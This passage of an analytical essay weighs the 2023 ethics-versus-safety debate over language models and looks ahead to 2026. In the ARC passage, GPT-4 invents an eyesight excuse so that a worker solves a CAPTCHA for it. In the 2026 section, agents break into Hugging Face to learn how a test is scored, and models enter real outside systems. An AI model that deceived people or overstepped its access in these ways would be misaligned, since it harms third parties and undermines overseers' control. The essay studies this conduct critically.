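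The critics focused on the help GPT-4 got from humans. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* credits Melanie Mitchell with pointing out that there was a great deal of it. In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the same blogger argues that the model had finished its original task before the question about robots came up, and that a fair researcher would have stopped when the model got stuck.

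They are right that this did not demonstrate autonomy. ARC says it helped on purpose, to explore abilities just out of reach of current models. That is a sensible way to look ahead, but the anecdote is misleading when people retell it without mentioning the help. Still, nobody told the model to lie. The hint was about who could solve the puzzle, and the model produced the excuse about eyesight on its own.

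Someone who accepts Bender's account could answer that a system without communicative intent can't lie, and that the web contains many excuses for a model to imitate. Even if so, the worker believed the excuse and solved the puzzle, so he was deceived whether or not the model had any intent. The ethics camp could argue more persuasively from the same record that the people who designed the test, supplied the false name and let the exchange continue were the ones accountable for deceiving him.

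*ARC Evals new report* describes the follow-up. The testers thought it "highly unlikely" that casual users who couldn't train the models further could get these versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to surviving and copying themselves unaided. However, the released version of GPT-4 completed three more of the tasks than the early version, even though OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be harmless as well as helpful.

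### Whether present harms require incompetence

False answers are the obvious case of a harm that should shrink as models improve. Even so, how far it shrinks depends on the reader. Suppose that a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and people check half of what it tells them, so that 10 errors get through. A better chatbot gets 5 wrong, but people have come to trust it and check only one answer in ten, so 4.5 get through. That is an improvement. If people now ask it ten times as many questions, though, 45 errors get through where there used to be 10. (The numbers are invented, and the total number of useful answers would also have gone up.)

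The other harms the two camps argued about depend on ability in different ways:

| Harm | If models are highly capable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Shrinks per answer, but may grow in total | Fewer mistakes, less checking, more use |
| Bias | Stays, unless developers work on it | A better predictor can copy a biased decision more exactly |
| Labour and energy costs | Stays, and may grow | Ability doesn't raise anyone's pay, and people run useful models more often |
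| Concentration of power | Grows | The owners control something more valuable |
| Job loss | Grows | Employers can replace more people and have less reason to hire them back |
| Persuasion | Grows | Arguments get better and contain fewer mistakes |
| Cyberattack | Grows | More attacks succeed, and attackers need less skill |
| Loss of control | Grows from almost nothing | A weak system can't resist its makers for long |

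Most of the harms that Bender and Hanna describe would remain even if they were completely wrong about what models can do. Only false information would clearly become less of a problem in any respect, and some harms, such as job loss, would get worse. They describe employers laying people off and then rehiring them at lower pay to correct a machine's output, a threat they say helped bring on the Hollywood strikes. An employer with a really capable model could lay people off without rehiring them.

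Concentration of power is the most awkward risk for the ethics camp. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors objected to a few companies gaining so much power, while insisting that the companies' products were much less impressive than advertised. If the products had been that poor, the companies' power would have rested on hype and might have faded with it. Power based on machines that can do a skilled person's work will last longer. The ethics camp could have made its political case at least as strongly by granting the safety camp's first premise.

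The limitations of language models offered some protection against misuse in 2023. OpenAI's testers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, but that its factual errors made it less useful for propaganda. They also found it poor at building working exploits for the software vulnerabilities it found. Each improvement that makes a chatbot more helpful to honest users also removes a little of that protection.

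### Hinton and Ng look for common ground

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, was at first skeptical of the extinction statement. In 2015, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, he had compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The week after the statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his readers, that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He quoted Bender's list of real harms with approval, although he thought AI's overall effect was hugely positive and she plainly did not. He also respected Hinton and Bengio too much to dismiss them, and promised to talk to people who were worried.

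In June 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng published a conversation in which they agreed that AI researchers needed a consensus like that of climate scientists. Without one, Hinton said, other people could "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas" (Analytics India Magazine, *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*). He told Ng that some people believe chatbots understand what they say "and some people believe they are just stochastic parrots" (Quanta Magazine, *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*). He hoped that agreeing on this question first would bring researchers closer to a shared view of the risks.

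Ng and Hinton already agreed about understanding. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng says that he usually avoids the question because there is no accepted scientific test, but that he is comfortable saying language models understand the world to some extent. His main evidence is Othello-GPT. He also mentions that a model tuned to follow instructions in English can then follow them in other languages, which he finds hard to explain unless the model understands something.

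The plan did not work on Ng. By the end of October he had spoken to several worried people and found their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (Ng, 2023), he says the arguments amount to "it could happen", and that he can't disprove them, just as he can't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe everyone out.

His comparison is unfair in one way, because several companies were openly spending billions of dollars to build machines that outperform people, while nobody was trying to bring the aliens closer. But he had found a real gap in the safety argument, which goes from "nobody can reliably control such a system" to "catastrophe is possible" and leaves out what the system would do and how people would fail to stop it. Defenders of the argument can reply that nobody can predict a much better chess player's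 moves either, only that the player will win. That reply is reasonable if the machine will be that much better than people, but it does little to persuade someone who doubts that.

Hinton and Ng agreed that models understand but disagreed about extinction risk, while Hinton and Marcus were both deeply worried despite disagreeing about understanding. Agreeing about understanding was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for agreeing about risk, which was a problem for Hinton's plan.

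### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, four researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a sold-out concert hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records that support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. The opponents won because the side that gains votes wins. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system seems to have broken down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The win is weak evidence of persuasion, because nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied, and a difference in who replied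 could easily account for the three-point swing. Although 92% had said at the start that they were willing to change their minds, there was hardly any net change, and most still supported the motion.

Von Wendt supports the safety camp and admits his bias, but his table of the speakers' positions is useful. LeCun again accepted that superhuman AI was possible but trusted engineers to make it docile, so he denied step 3 of the safety argument. Mitchell denied step 1 because she thought AI would remain below human level for a long time. Proof that superhuman AI would arrive in 2030 would have refuted Mitchell's main argument without affecting LeCun's.

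Mitchell also argued that the topic takes attention away from real, short-term risks. That may well be true, but it doesn't count against the motion, because a threat can be real even if discussing it distracts from other risks.

The discussion under von Wendt's post gives a small example of how easily claims about ability are confused with claims about risk. He had listed Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10 to 50%. Bengio replied in the comments that the figure was for superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Treating it as the probability of a catastrophe skips every step of the argument from superhuman AI to catastrophe.

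### Errors and break-ins in 2026

Three years later the models are far more capable, and they still give false answers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. The same model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 that month, so a model can be excellent at puzzles and still guess often. In the firm's October tests, one of Google's leading models guessed only 4% of the time. Developers therefore seem able to train out at least some of the guessing.

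*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported on a non-profit's test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. About one in seven of their October answers on the practicalities of voting was wrong or out of date, and a voter who gets one of these simple facts wrong may lose the chance to vote. Bender and Hanna's warning about people trusting fluent text has held up well here. Their explanation has held up less well, because a lack of reasoning can't be the main reason for such errors in models that prove theorems.

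The safety camp has evidence too. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

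In 2023 a researcher had to click the buttons for GPT-4 and remind it whom to ask for help. The agents of 2026 did things that nobody had asked for and that their makers had not prevented, a small-scale version of what steps 2 and 3 of the safety argument predict. They did not permanently escape human control, and human mistakes contributed, so the ethics camp's demand that builders be held accountable applies here as much as it does to a wrongful arrest. "Parrot" seems a poor description of an agent that breaks into a company to find out its own score, but the company would have the same damage to repair whether or not the description fit.

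Some people in the safety camp have become much more alarmed. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor. Hinton told the BBC around the same time that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

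### Was the question about ability a stand-in?

The answer clearly mattered to some people's views on risk. Bengio and Hinton became worried because the models surprised them, and they would presumably have relaxed if progress had stopped in 2023. Some arithmetic shows why AI's abilities mattered so much to people who reason as they do. At the Munk debate, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping everyone out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark thought the risk from AI was above 10%. With 8 billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance amounts to 80 expected deaths, and a 10% chance to 800 million. Which figure is closer matters a great deal to anyone who ranks dangers by expected deaths, and it depends heavily on what AI will be able to do.

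Bender and Hanna start from the people already being harmed and the companies and agencies responsible, and they ask for research on harms that investigators can document. On this view, a made-up probability multiplied by 8 billion doesn't outweigh an actual arrest, however large the product. New evidence about what the models can do could change Tegmark's estimate a lot without changing Bender and Hanna's priorities. Because this disagreement is about values, it would have remained even if both sides had agreed completely about GPT-4.

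Ng wrote that many people worried about AI risk were sincere, but that others could gain speaking fees, donations or campaign contributions by spreading fear, and that some large companies wanted licensing rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Hinton replied that his leaving Google to speak freely did not fit the theory of a "big-tech conspiracy" (exchange quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* adds that the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly played down the risk, while the warnings came from the leaders of specialised AI companies.

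That weakens the charge, though the specialised companies had products to sell too. Ng also had a financial interest. His example of the harm done by fear was that it put off students taking courses from a company in his own fund's portfolio. Almost everybody in the dispute had something to gain from their view of AI, so pointing out the other side's interests settled very little.

There was also resentment over whose warnings counted. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google in the dispute over the parrots paper, whereas Hinton left on good terms two years later, said the company had done nothing wrong, and readily found a television audience. Yet the safety camp also felt unheard. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that its single sentence was meant to help.

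People used the question of whether the models understood language to decide who deserved a hearing on risk. If the models were parrots, the engineers who saw a mind in them had fooled themselves, and their forecasts could be ignored. Bender and Hanna used this inference when they dismissed "doomers" for citing junk science. The opposing inference was that if the models did understand, the critics had got the main technical question wrong and could be ignored on everything else. Hinton came close to this when he blamed a "crazy idea" for the public's calm.

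Both inferences are bad, because someone's views on Othello-GPT or on whether models reason, right or wrong, don't show whether they understand what data workers earn or who is harmed when a chatbot misleads a voter. To judge the risks of cyberattacks, persuasion and loss of control, the camps needed to know what the models could do, and the evidence since 2023 has favoured the people who were worried. On bias, labour and the power of a few companies, the camps mostly argued about whether models were parrots instead of whom to protect first and whom to hold responsible, a question no test of a language model could have settled.
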